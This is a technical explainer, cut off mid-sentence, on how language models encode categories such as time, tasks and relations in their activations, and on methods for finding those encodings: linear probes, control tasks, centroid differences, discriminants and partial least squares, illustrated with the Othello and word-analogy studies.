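# How neural networks represent time, procedures and relations in their activations

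## What it means for a category to be encoded in activation space

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using stored numbers called weights that training has adjusted to fit examples. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, the activations change with the input. Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, largely involves looking for patterns in activations that match something a person can name, such as that a picture contains a dog, a sentence is in French, or an event fell on a Tuesday. When researchers find such a pattern, they say that the network encodes the category. They may mean only that the weekday can be recovered from the activations with statistical methods, or they may be making the stronger claim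 that the network uses those activations to work out its answer.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of the examples come from language models, nearly all of them transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the 2020 model GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's vector, called the residual stream, as a running sum. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. At the end, the model compares the last token's vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and converts the resulting scores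 into probabilities for the next token. In this setting "an activation" usually means a whole vector at one layer and one token, often the residual stream. It has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A layer consists of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately, and a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head shrinks each token's vector to a much shorter one, often 64 or 128 numbers long. At each position, it takes a weighted average of the short vectors for the tokens up to that point, with more weight on tokens that better match that position. It then adds a transformed copy of the average to the residual stream there. In "Ana's flight leaves on Friday and lands the next day", a head could copy something about "Friday" into the vector at "day", five words later.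 Elhage and colleagues avoid the older habit of treating the residual stream at a token as that token's "embedding" because they believe it often holds information about other tokens.

If you rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the surrounding matrices to match, the model behaves identically. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to have a meaning of its own. Researchers study the shapes that activations form instead, because asking what one coordinate stands for is usually the wrong question.

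### Directions, subspaces, manifolds and clusters

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, so that each text is a dot on a sheet of graph paper. Suppose also that, for sentences about books from known years, the dots for old books lie towards the lower left and the dots for recent ones towards the upper right. An arrow from lower left to upper right is then a direction, meaning a line along which a property varies. We can read the year from how far along the arrow a dot lies, which is a weighted sum of its two numbers, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂. The dot's distance to either side of the arrow doesn't affect this reading and may reflect something else, such as the book's language.

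Sentences about animals might instead form separate clumps, one for dogs and one for horses. Each clump is a cluster, and its average position is the centroid. Subtracting one centroid from the other gives an arrow, so the same dots can be described in terms of clusters or directions. The days of the week might form a ring, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found this arrangement. A ring is a manifold, a curve or curved surface on which the values of a concept lie. No single arrow can put the days in their cyclic order, so reading them takes both numbers, and therefore the whole sheet. A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the sheet is one flat slice through that much larger space. Such a slice is a subspace, the set of all points reachable by combining a few chosen directions.

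### Times, tasks and relations

To find how a language model represents "dog" or "Paris", a researcher can collect sentences that contain the word, read the activation at that word, and compare it with activations at other words. Many of the things a model has to track aren't tied to a particular word, so a researcher can't start looking for them this way.

Some categories are temporal, such as a weekday, a date, a duration, or which of two events came first. In "The shop closed on Friday and reopened two days later", the shop reopened on Sunday, though the word "Sunday" does not appear. Other categories are procedural, meaning that they concern what the model is doing. Given "hot cold, tall short, fast", a capable model continues with "slow". The task of giving opposites isn't stated in the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. The current step in a longer calculation is also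 a procedural category. Still other categories are relational, such as capital-of, which holds between France and Paris, or who owns what. "Ana has the violin and Ben has the drum" contains the same words as "Ana has the drum and Ben has the violin", so even a perfect encoding of "violin" would not distinguish the two sentences. The model needs some record of which item goes with which person, which researchers call binding.

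Because no single token carries these categories, researchers don't know in advance which token's activation to read. Attention heads may have moved the relevant information to the verb, the full stop or the last word of the prompt. The categories also tend to correlate with other features of the text. Texts about Sundays mention churches more often than texts about Tuesdays do, so a direction that separates the two days may turn out to represent churches. A relation holds between two things, so it may be detectable only in the difference between their activations and not in either activation alone.

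### The word-analogy results

That last possibility was the first to attract wide attention. Before transformers, researchers trained simpler models that gave each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appeared in. Words of the same sort ended up close together. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) mentions country names, composers and universities as groups that tend to form clusters. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), Mikolov, Yih and Zweig subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". They concluded that each relation has its own offset, which leads from one word in a pair to the other. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) applies the same arithmetic to capitals,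 where Madrid minus Spain plus France is nearer to Paris than to any other word. In the original study, the method correctly answered almost 40% of the questions about grammatical analogies, a lower score than the famous examples suggest.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced word vectors trained on how often words occur together, which then raised scores on analogy questions to 75%, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger test, with 99,200 questions covering 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each relation. The paper's own GloVe vectors scored 80.4% on the older test but only 28.5% on the new one, so poor training cannot explain the drop. In the older test, two versions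 of the country–capital relation, one of the easiest for the offset method, made up 56.72% of the questions about meaning. On the new test, scores were fairly good for inflections such as student–students, but reached 20% for only three of the ten relations that build one word out of another, such as life–lifeless.

High scores on analogy tests depend partly on the standard rule that none of the three question words can be the answer. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, cite earlier work by Tal Linzen in which accuracy drops to zero without this rule. In the singular–plural category, one can get 70% right by ignoring the relation and choosing the nearest neighbour of the third word. A low score doesn't prove that the relation is missing, either. Instead of using a single offset, Drozd and colleagues learned each relation from dozens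 of pairs, scoring each candidate on its similarity to the question word and on whether it belonged to the right class of answers. With one set of vectors, this raised accuracy on word-building relations from 11.2% to 45.6%, so the vectors already held much of the information in a form that one subtraction could not extract.

### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the version of the general idea behind these results that most researchers now cite. They proposed that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network keeps track of, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give. If feature *i* has direction *W*ᵢ and is present with strength *x*ᵢ, the activation is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂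 + … The features can be complicated functions of the text; only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. One reason they give for the proposal is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so it can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step. This idea is known as the "linear representation hypothesis", a phrase that Lee and colleagues found in two new papers in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

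Through superposition, a network can store more features than its activations have dimensions. Only as many directions as there are dimensions can be at right angles to one another, so the directions of some features must overlap. In a well-known demonstration, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions were then 72 degrees apart, so one feature at full strength produced a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each neighbour. The network can filter out such small errors as long as few features are active at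 once. Higher-dimensional spaces can hold many more features, because the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes the same toy model by comparing the number of features the network represents with its number of dimensions. If there are no more features than dimensions, the features' directions can all be at right angles, but otherwise some must overlap. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), common and important features get their own directions, while rare and unimportant ones share space. If large models behave likewise, a distinction that matters in almost every sentence should be easier to isolate than an obscure relation. A weak reading along a supposed "Tuesday" direction may also be only interference from other features. Researchers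 build sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition; these networks try to split an activation back into its few active directions. Superposition is still a problem, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider the interference it leaves in a model's weights a central issue for explaining the model as a whole rather than one example at a time.

### How strong a claim, and about what?

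The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form holds that some are. Lee and colleagues, who take the distinction from a 2024 essay by Smith, point out that one good counterexample refutes the strong form, and several exist, including the weekday rings. How much of the hypothesis survives depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. They dispute only the first. Their rings still lie in flat, low-dimensional subspaces, and the activation can still be a sum of what those subspaces contain. The weak form can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't a direction was not one of the "some".

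There is also the matter of what it takes for a feature to be a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three readings in circulation:

- **Shared subspace.** Take pairs that differ in the concept alone, such as king–queen and man–woman. The differences all point along one common line.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe, which is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can read off the concept's value.
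- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone. Researchers call this steering.

They checked all three in the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA-2. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the differences over all word pairs but one, then checked whether the difference for the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, including country–capital, it matched the average direction much more closely than the differences for random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, on which the word vectors of 2016 had also done badly. A French-to-Spanish direction built from word pairs distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not, as expected. They also added increasingly large multiples of a male-to-female vector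 to the activation for the prompt "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the five most likely words.

Park and colleagues also proved that the three readings agree if angles are measured by a rule that puts concepts that can vary independently at right angles. Training does not settle which rule is right, since one can stretch the axes of the space, compensate elsewhere, and leave every output unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show the consequence in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1), doubling the scale of the first axis turns the steering vector into (2, 1), but the probe must become (½, 1) to give the same output. The two now point in different directions, though the model's behaviour has not changed. It is therefore risky to assume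 that pushing along the direction that reads a category best will change the category.

The proof covers only the last activation before the model picks a word, and only concepts with two values. Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and a concept like the day of the week has seven values and no opposite. Park et al. later extended the account to concepts without a natural contrast in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which represents whole categories as polytopes, the generalization of polygons to any number of dimensions.

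Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with a claim specific enough to be falsified. The claim names a model, a layer and position, a feature, and a set of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix *W* and constant *b* turn the activation *h* into a prediction *Wh* + *b* whose average error stays under a limit fixed beforehand. Whether the model *uses* the representation is a separate claim, which needs an intervention and a matching change in the output. Wu (2026) argues in philosophical terms in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a successful probe shows that a variable is recoverable, but not by itself that the system's own processing draws on it.

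Whether a category appears to be linearly encoded can depend on how it is defined. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The probes reached 99% accuracy when classifying stones as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, but only 62 to 75% when classifying them as black or white. The lower scores had looked like evidence against a linear encoding.

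## Choosing the examples and the place to read

"The model represents time" is too vague to test. It becomes a claim that an experiment could refute once it specifies the four things Lee and colleagues ask for: a model, a location in it, a definition of the feature, and a dataset. An example is the claim that a linear probe at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, applied at the last full stop in short texts about invented festivals, can predict with 90% accuracy whether the event just named was the earlier of two.

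Lee and colleagues argue that changing any of the four parts produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence. Their example is gender. Park, Choe and Veitch looked for a direction leading from "king" to "queen", while Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Both features are called "gender", but a result about one may not hold for the other. A result for one model also may not hold for a model trained on other data.

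### The Othello probes

It is easy to define the feature wrongly. In the Othello model, for example, linear probes could sort discs by owner much better than by colour. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that non-linear probes read the board from its activations better than linear ones did.

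*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares linear and non-linear probes layer by layer. At the first layer, linear probes for colour scored barely above the 61.8% achieved by always guessing the most common state of a square at that point in the game. Non-linear probes reached 98.7% at a later layer.

Colour was an awkward category because the model predicts moves for both sides in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probes scored 90.9% even at the first layer.

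Colour was hard for a linear probe to read because it depends on the product of two variables. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* × *t* = +1. A non-linear probe can learn to compute this product, but no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals it, so a linear probe can fail on colour even if the activations encode both numbers perfectly.

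Nanda and colleagues also pushed activations along the new directions to change the state of a square. This reduced the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves, judged against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10 across 1,000 test positions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

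A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong category. This explanation can become an excuse, since anyone who tries enough categories will eventually find one that fits. The Othello relabelling is convincing because it follows from the rules of the game, works on games that were not used to train the probe, and predicts the effects of editing the activations.

### Labels that leak

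A probe can also succeed without detecting the category if the label leaks, meaning that the probe can predict it from something simpler, such as the length of the prompt. Many studies that check for leaks report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

An activation's position in the text often leaks information about the label a probe is trained to predict. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step working and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer at once. Some of the copied activations made the answer correct, and a linear probe predicted which ones with an average AUC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B. But earlier activations succeeded more often than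 later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. To check for this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUC of only 0.55.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured the leak from prompt length. A probe predicted whether a model would solve a programming task, with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for the number of tokens in the prompt. After Di Cicco subtracted a linear fit to prompt length from each of the activation's 2,560 numbers, the probe still reached 0.842. This subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but more flexible models using length alone did no better than 0.657.

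The wording of a text can also reveal its label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes for the capabilities that a query calls for, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for classifiers that used only the text. This gap is good evidence that the probes relied on more than the vocabulary cues those classifiers could use.

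The two classes may also differ in the format of their examples. Several studies use probes to test whether models recognise that they are being tested, and score those probes on a dataset in which the "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" examples are real user requests. Noël (2026) found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that a direction built to contain no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

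### A future state printed in the prompt

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, set out to learn whether a language model represents what would follow from an action it doesn't take. Each prompt described a small graph in which two opening actions, A and B, led through named states to rewards. The model had to answer A or B. Just before the model answered, a probe would read its activations for the final state of the path it was about to reject.

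Sion first checked whether a very simple program could find the supposed future state from the text, and it could. In all 300 pilot graphs, that state matched the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could therefore have passed by finding the lowest number, without any representation of a path.

Sion's first repair was to have the probe predict the second state on the rejected path, which had four steps. The probe had to be right on both graphs in a pair that differed in that path. It was right on both in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. In exploratory work, a better representation of the candidate states raised the probe's score to 69%, but this work also revealed another leak. Only two states appeared at the second step, so identifying the one on the chosen path also identified the one on the rejected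 path. A control that used this process of elimination scored 82%.

The next design ruled that out. The rejected path now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two graphs in each pair swapped these outcomes but kept the same model choice and list of candidates. In the main condition, the rules that differed came after the candidates' names in the prompt, so the activations read at those names were identical in both graphs. A decoder using only those activations and the model's choice could therefore be right on only one graph of each pair. Sion also lengthened the dead ends, because the answer could be inferred from how often each name appeared.

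In this condition the probe scored 52.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (*p* = 0.18). The same method identified the first state on the *chosen* path from 12 candidates 88.6% of the time, so it could read at least some of the graph. Sion concludes that this probe did not detect the rejected future and leaves open whether the model represents it in some other way.

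### Pairs, series and templates

Sion's final design relies on minimal pairs, examples that differ in the category and as little else as possible. Anything the two members share, such as topic or length, can't explain a difference between their activations. But splitting a pair between the training and test sets can distort a probe's measured accuracy. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe on pairs in which a passage either agreed or disagreed with a known answer. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance. Each test example was nearly a copy of a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised accuracy to 56%.

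To see whether an encoding is a line, a curve or a set of separate clusters, researchers need a graded series, in which the category takes many ordered values. A yes-or-no contrast can't show this. Examples in Lee and colleagues' survey include latitude, longitude and the release dates of books. A series of durations could run from a minute to a year, with some values held out to test whether they fall in the right place between their neighbours. The series should mix units, as in "90 minutes", "2 hours" and "1 day". Otherwise the printed number rises with the duration, and the probe may learn the number instead of the duration.

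The wording around the examples also matters. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then used every combination with the same tasks. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In this design, rewriting one sentence of framing would have changed the direction far more than adding tasks, which would barely have changed it. This is a reason to use held-out templates, training the probe on some wordings and testing it on others. Changing the whole format, for example from prose to a table, is a harder test of whether an encoding is abstract.

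### Control tasks and shuffled labels

With thousands of numbers per activation, a probe can learn a lot that has nothing to do with the category. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising.

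Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising well, and argues that more powerful probes give a better picture of what information is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the same probes are applied to an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. It is still a useful baseline as long as the random labels preserve whatever might leak, which is why Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled within positions.

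Small datasets also need a chance baseline, because even a random direction can score well on them. Yen's trained probe separated 108 claims from 62 others with an AUC of 0.98 at the last layer, where 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After correction for the 21 layers tried, the result was significant under two ways of drawing random directions but not under a third.

### Which token and which layer

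In these models, attention runs only backwards, so the chosen token must come after all the words that determine the label. It also helps to choose the same token in every example, such as a full stop, so that its identity reveals nothing about the label. Di Cicco read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code that a probe might judge directly. Information about a task can be readable at every token but transferable to another prompt from only a few, so being readable isn't enough to make a token the right choice.

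Probing early layers is particularly risky because linear probes identify the printed word best there, as *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. Hewitt and Liang found that this could reverse a comparison between layers. In the language model ELMo, the first layer was more accurate than the second at labelling parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

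Trying every layer and reporting the best test score inflates the result. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data and then scores it once on untouched examples. Sion chose the layer where the probe best identified the first state on the chosen path, which a probe should be able to read. An earlier version used the score on the rejected path, where every layer was near chance. At the layer selected this way, the probe identified the first state on the chosen path only 40% of the time.

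### A dataset for "before" and "after"

Suppose the category is whether an event was the earlier or the later of two. Ordinary sentences contain at least two confounds. One is *order of mention*, because writers often, but not always, tell events in the order they happened. *Improving Temporal Relation Extraction with a Globally Acquired Statistical Resource* (2018) reports that, in one collection of news text, the event mentioned first happened later in about 30 to 40% of pairs. The other is *typical order*, because some events usually come before others. The same paper finds that chopping almost always comes before tasting, so a probe might get the order right from the verbs alone.

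Swapping "before" for "after" isn't enough, because the probe could just detect the word. In a study of brain responses, Politzer-Ahles, Xiang and Almeida (2017), in *"Before" and "after"*, used each word both at the start of a sentence and in the middle, which separates the word from the order of mention. For typical order, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, offer a remedy: invented events such as Wugfest and Daxday, about which a model should know nothing. Combining the two ideas and adding a second sentence that names one of the events gives eight texts:

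| First sentence | Label if followed by "This note is about Wugfest." | Label if followed by "This note is about Daxday." |
|---|---|---|
| Wugfest took place before Daxday. | earlier | later |
| Wugfest took place after Daxday. | later | earlier |
| Before Wugfest, Daxday took place. | later | earlier |
| After Wugfest, Daxday took place. | earlier | later |

Swapping the two names throughout gives eight more texts, for a total of 16. The researcher reads the activation at the last full stop. The event in question is the earlier one in half of the texts whose first sentence mentions it first, and in half of those whose first sentence mentions it second. The same is true of the texts that call it Wugfest and those that call it Daxday. Order of mention and typical order therefore no longer predict the label, and neither does the word "before".

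The correct label depends on the combination of the connective, its place in the sentence and the event named at the end. As with colour in Othello, no weighted sum of these three cues gives the label, so a linear probe should succeed only if the network has already combined them. An untrained network is a good extra baseline because it might mix the cues by accident. All 16 versions of a name pair should go together in either the training data or the test data, and the test should use new names and new wordings, such as "happened" for "took place".

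The design also controls for a subtler difference between "before" and "after" that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues discuss. "After the scientist submitted the paper" implies that the scientist did submit it, while "before the scientist submitted the paper" leaves this open. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so detecting this difference doesn't help a probe predict the label.

Before training a probe, the researcher should test whether the model can identify which event came first. Brubaker and colleagues found that models generally did better than chance on such questions, but a particular model may not. Sion dropped a model that chose correctly only 56% of the time on simple graphs, because a failed probe would have been hard to interpret in a model that couldn't do the task.

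## Extracting a candidate direction, subspace or cluster

Suppose a researcher has recorded one activation vector for each text in a labelled dataset, such as the Wugfest notes with many different pairs of names. The next step is to use these vectors to find a candidate encoding, which may be a direction, a subspace or a set of clusters. Different methods can find quite different candidates in the same activations.

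### Difference of centroids

The simplest method is to average the activations for each label and subtract:

*v* = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the centroid of the activations labelled "earlier" and μ₀ the centroid of those labelled "later". Researchers also call *v* the mass-mean direction, and contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, adds it to activations. To use *v* as a classifier, one computes the weighted sum *v*·*h* for an activation *h* and checks whether it is above the midpoint between *v*·μ₁ and *v*·μ₀.

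The difference-of-centroids method assumes that everything other than the category averages out. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that minimal pairs help because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members share. The method is a good first choice when examples are scarce, since it requires only two averages. It also extends to several categories. For example, seven weekdays give seven centroids, and the differences between them span at most six dimensions. Function vectors, which represent tasks, also start from averages, but they average the outputs of attention heads.

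### Logistic probes and linear discriminants

A logistic probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

P(earlier) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Training finds the weights *w* and bias *b* that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe models the log-odds of the label as a linear function of the activation, without assuming how activations are distributed. It suits researchers who have many examples and mainly want to predict the category accurately.

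With fewer examples than dimensions, a weighted sum can fit almost any labelling of the training data perfectly, so many different probes fit equally well. If the penalty is very weak, training tends towards the probe that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a problem that arises when the direction for truth isn't at right angles to the direction for another feature, and both features vary in the dataset. The probe then tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the other feature.

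The linear discriminant makes this tilt explicit:

*w* = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which measures how much each pair of coordinates varies together among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the label. If the two classes form Gaussian clouds (multidimensional bell curves) of the same shape, no other readout separates them better.

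The difficulty is estimating Σ. It has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 separate entries for activations with *d* numbers, or 2.4 to 4.7 million in the models that *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) covers. With too few examples it has no inverse at all. One solution, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses, is to keep only the 200 directions along which the activations vary most and compute the discriminant there. Another is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ:

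*w* = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

As λ grows, this vector turns towards the difference of centroids. A tiny λ doesn't necessarily recover the true discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that if Σ has no inverse, then as λ approaches zero the vector turns towards the part of the centroid difference that lies in directions where training examples of the same class don't vary. They may not vary there only because the sample was small.

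### A displacement to add and a readout to apply

A two-dimensional example shows how far apart these vectors can be. Let the centroids be (0, 0) and (2, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), and let both classes have the covariance

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36. Multiplying it by the centroid difference, (2, 0), gives about (5.6, −4.4), which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The discriminant therefore points about 39 degrees away from the centroid difference.

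The discriminant gives weight to the second coordinate, even though the classes have the same average there, because subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of the noise in the first. The score *h*₁ has a gap of 2 between the class averages and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 0.8*h*₂ leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. If the classes are Gaussian, this raises the AUC from 0.92 to 0.99.

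To turn a typical activation of the first class into one of the second, we can add the centroid difference, whereas the discriminant is a set of weights for computing a score. Adding (2, 0) moves the first centroid exactly onto the second. If we instead push along (1, −0.8) until the discriminant's score has risen by the same amount, we add about (1.22, −0.98). The first coordinate has then moved only 61% of the way, and the second has moved by almost a full standard deviation when it should not have moved at all. The probe gives this point the same score as the second centroid, but later layers may combine the coordinates differently and respond to the error.

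The distinction comes from brain imaging, where Haufe (2013) warned that a classifier can give large weights to sensors whose activity is unrelated to the brain process under study. The second coordinate corresponds to such a sensor here. Multiplying the readout (1, −0.8) by the covariance Σ recovers the displacement (0.36, 0). The readout and the displacement are guaranteed to point the same way only if activations vary equally in every direction, a condition that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also gives.

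The choice between a centroid difference and a logistic regression direction matters in real models, though not always by much. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then used the probe directions to make LLaMA-2 treat false statements about Spanish words as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model becomes as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones, the centroid difference scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and the logistic direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

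Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range between the discriminant and the centroid difference by varying λ in three newer models. They compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no vector could appear more effective just because it was applied more strongly. Reading worked best when λ was one to three times the average within-class variance, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the centroid difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe affected the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the centroid difference.

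The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the centroid difference, and vectors between the two had 27 to 56% more effect. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The centroid difference is therefore a good starting point for steering, but it may not be the best vector available.

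### Partial least squares for graded or paired labels

For a graded category, such as a duration or a year, there are no two centroids to subtract. Partial least squares (PLS) handles this case. Put the activations in the rows of a matrix *X* and the labels in a list *y*, and subtract the average from each. The first PLS direction is

*w*₁ ∝ *X*ᵀ*y*

This is a sum of all the activations, each weighted by how far its label lies above or below the average. Among all directions of the same length, it is the one whose scores covary most with the labels. If the labels take only two values, *w*₁ is a multiple of the centroid difference. To find a second direction, one subtracts from both *X* and *y* the parts that the first scores predict, then repeats the calculation. After *k* rounds, the directions span a *k*-dimensional subspace, and an ordinary regression within it predicts the label.

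Partial least squares (PLS) assumes that the label is roughly a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. According to *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), PLS is preferable to ordinary regression when the coordinates are correlated or outnumber the examples, and both are usually true of activations.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, applied partial least squares (PLS) to six properties, including birth year, population and latitude, with 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They used the model's own answers as labels rather than the true values. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven PLS directions explained 91% of the variance in birth years. For elevation, the worst case, PLS explained 43%. Shuffling the labels removed the effect.

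Heinzerling and Inui concluded that models store nearly all of this information in two to six dimensions, but the number of PLS directions may overstate the true number of dimensions. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, point out that when coordinates are correlated, PLS can need several directions to recover a single weighted sum. They also show that rotating the axes within the subspace doesn't change the regression's predictions on new data. A significant result for the whole subspace therefore doesn't justify naming one rotated axis.

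For a relation, PLS uses paired data instead of a list of numbers. Each row of *X* might hold the activations at a country's name, and the matching row of a second matrix *Z* the activations at its capital's name. This version of PLS, which *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes, applies a singular value decomposition to *X*ᵀ*Z* to find a series of paired directions, one for countries and one for capitals, whose scores covary as much as possible. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (2025) shows that, in a mathematical model with many dimensions and noisy data, this method detects the variation common to both matrices better than analysing each matrix separately.

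### Comparing shapes with supervised multidimensional scaling

PLS can't recover a ring from labels that simply number the weekdays from one to seven. One could replace each number with a point on a circle, but then the researcher has assumed the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for comparing several shapes on the same activations. The researcher describes each shape by a rule for the distance between two labels. If the labels for Monday to Sunday are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 6/7, and δ is the difference between two of them, three of the rules give:

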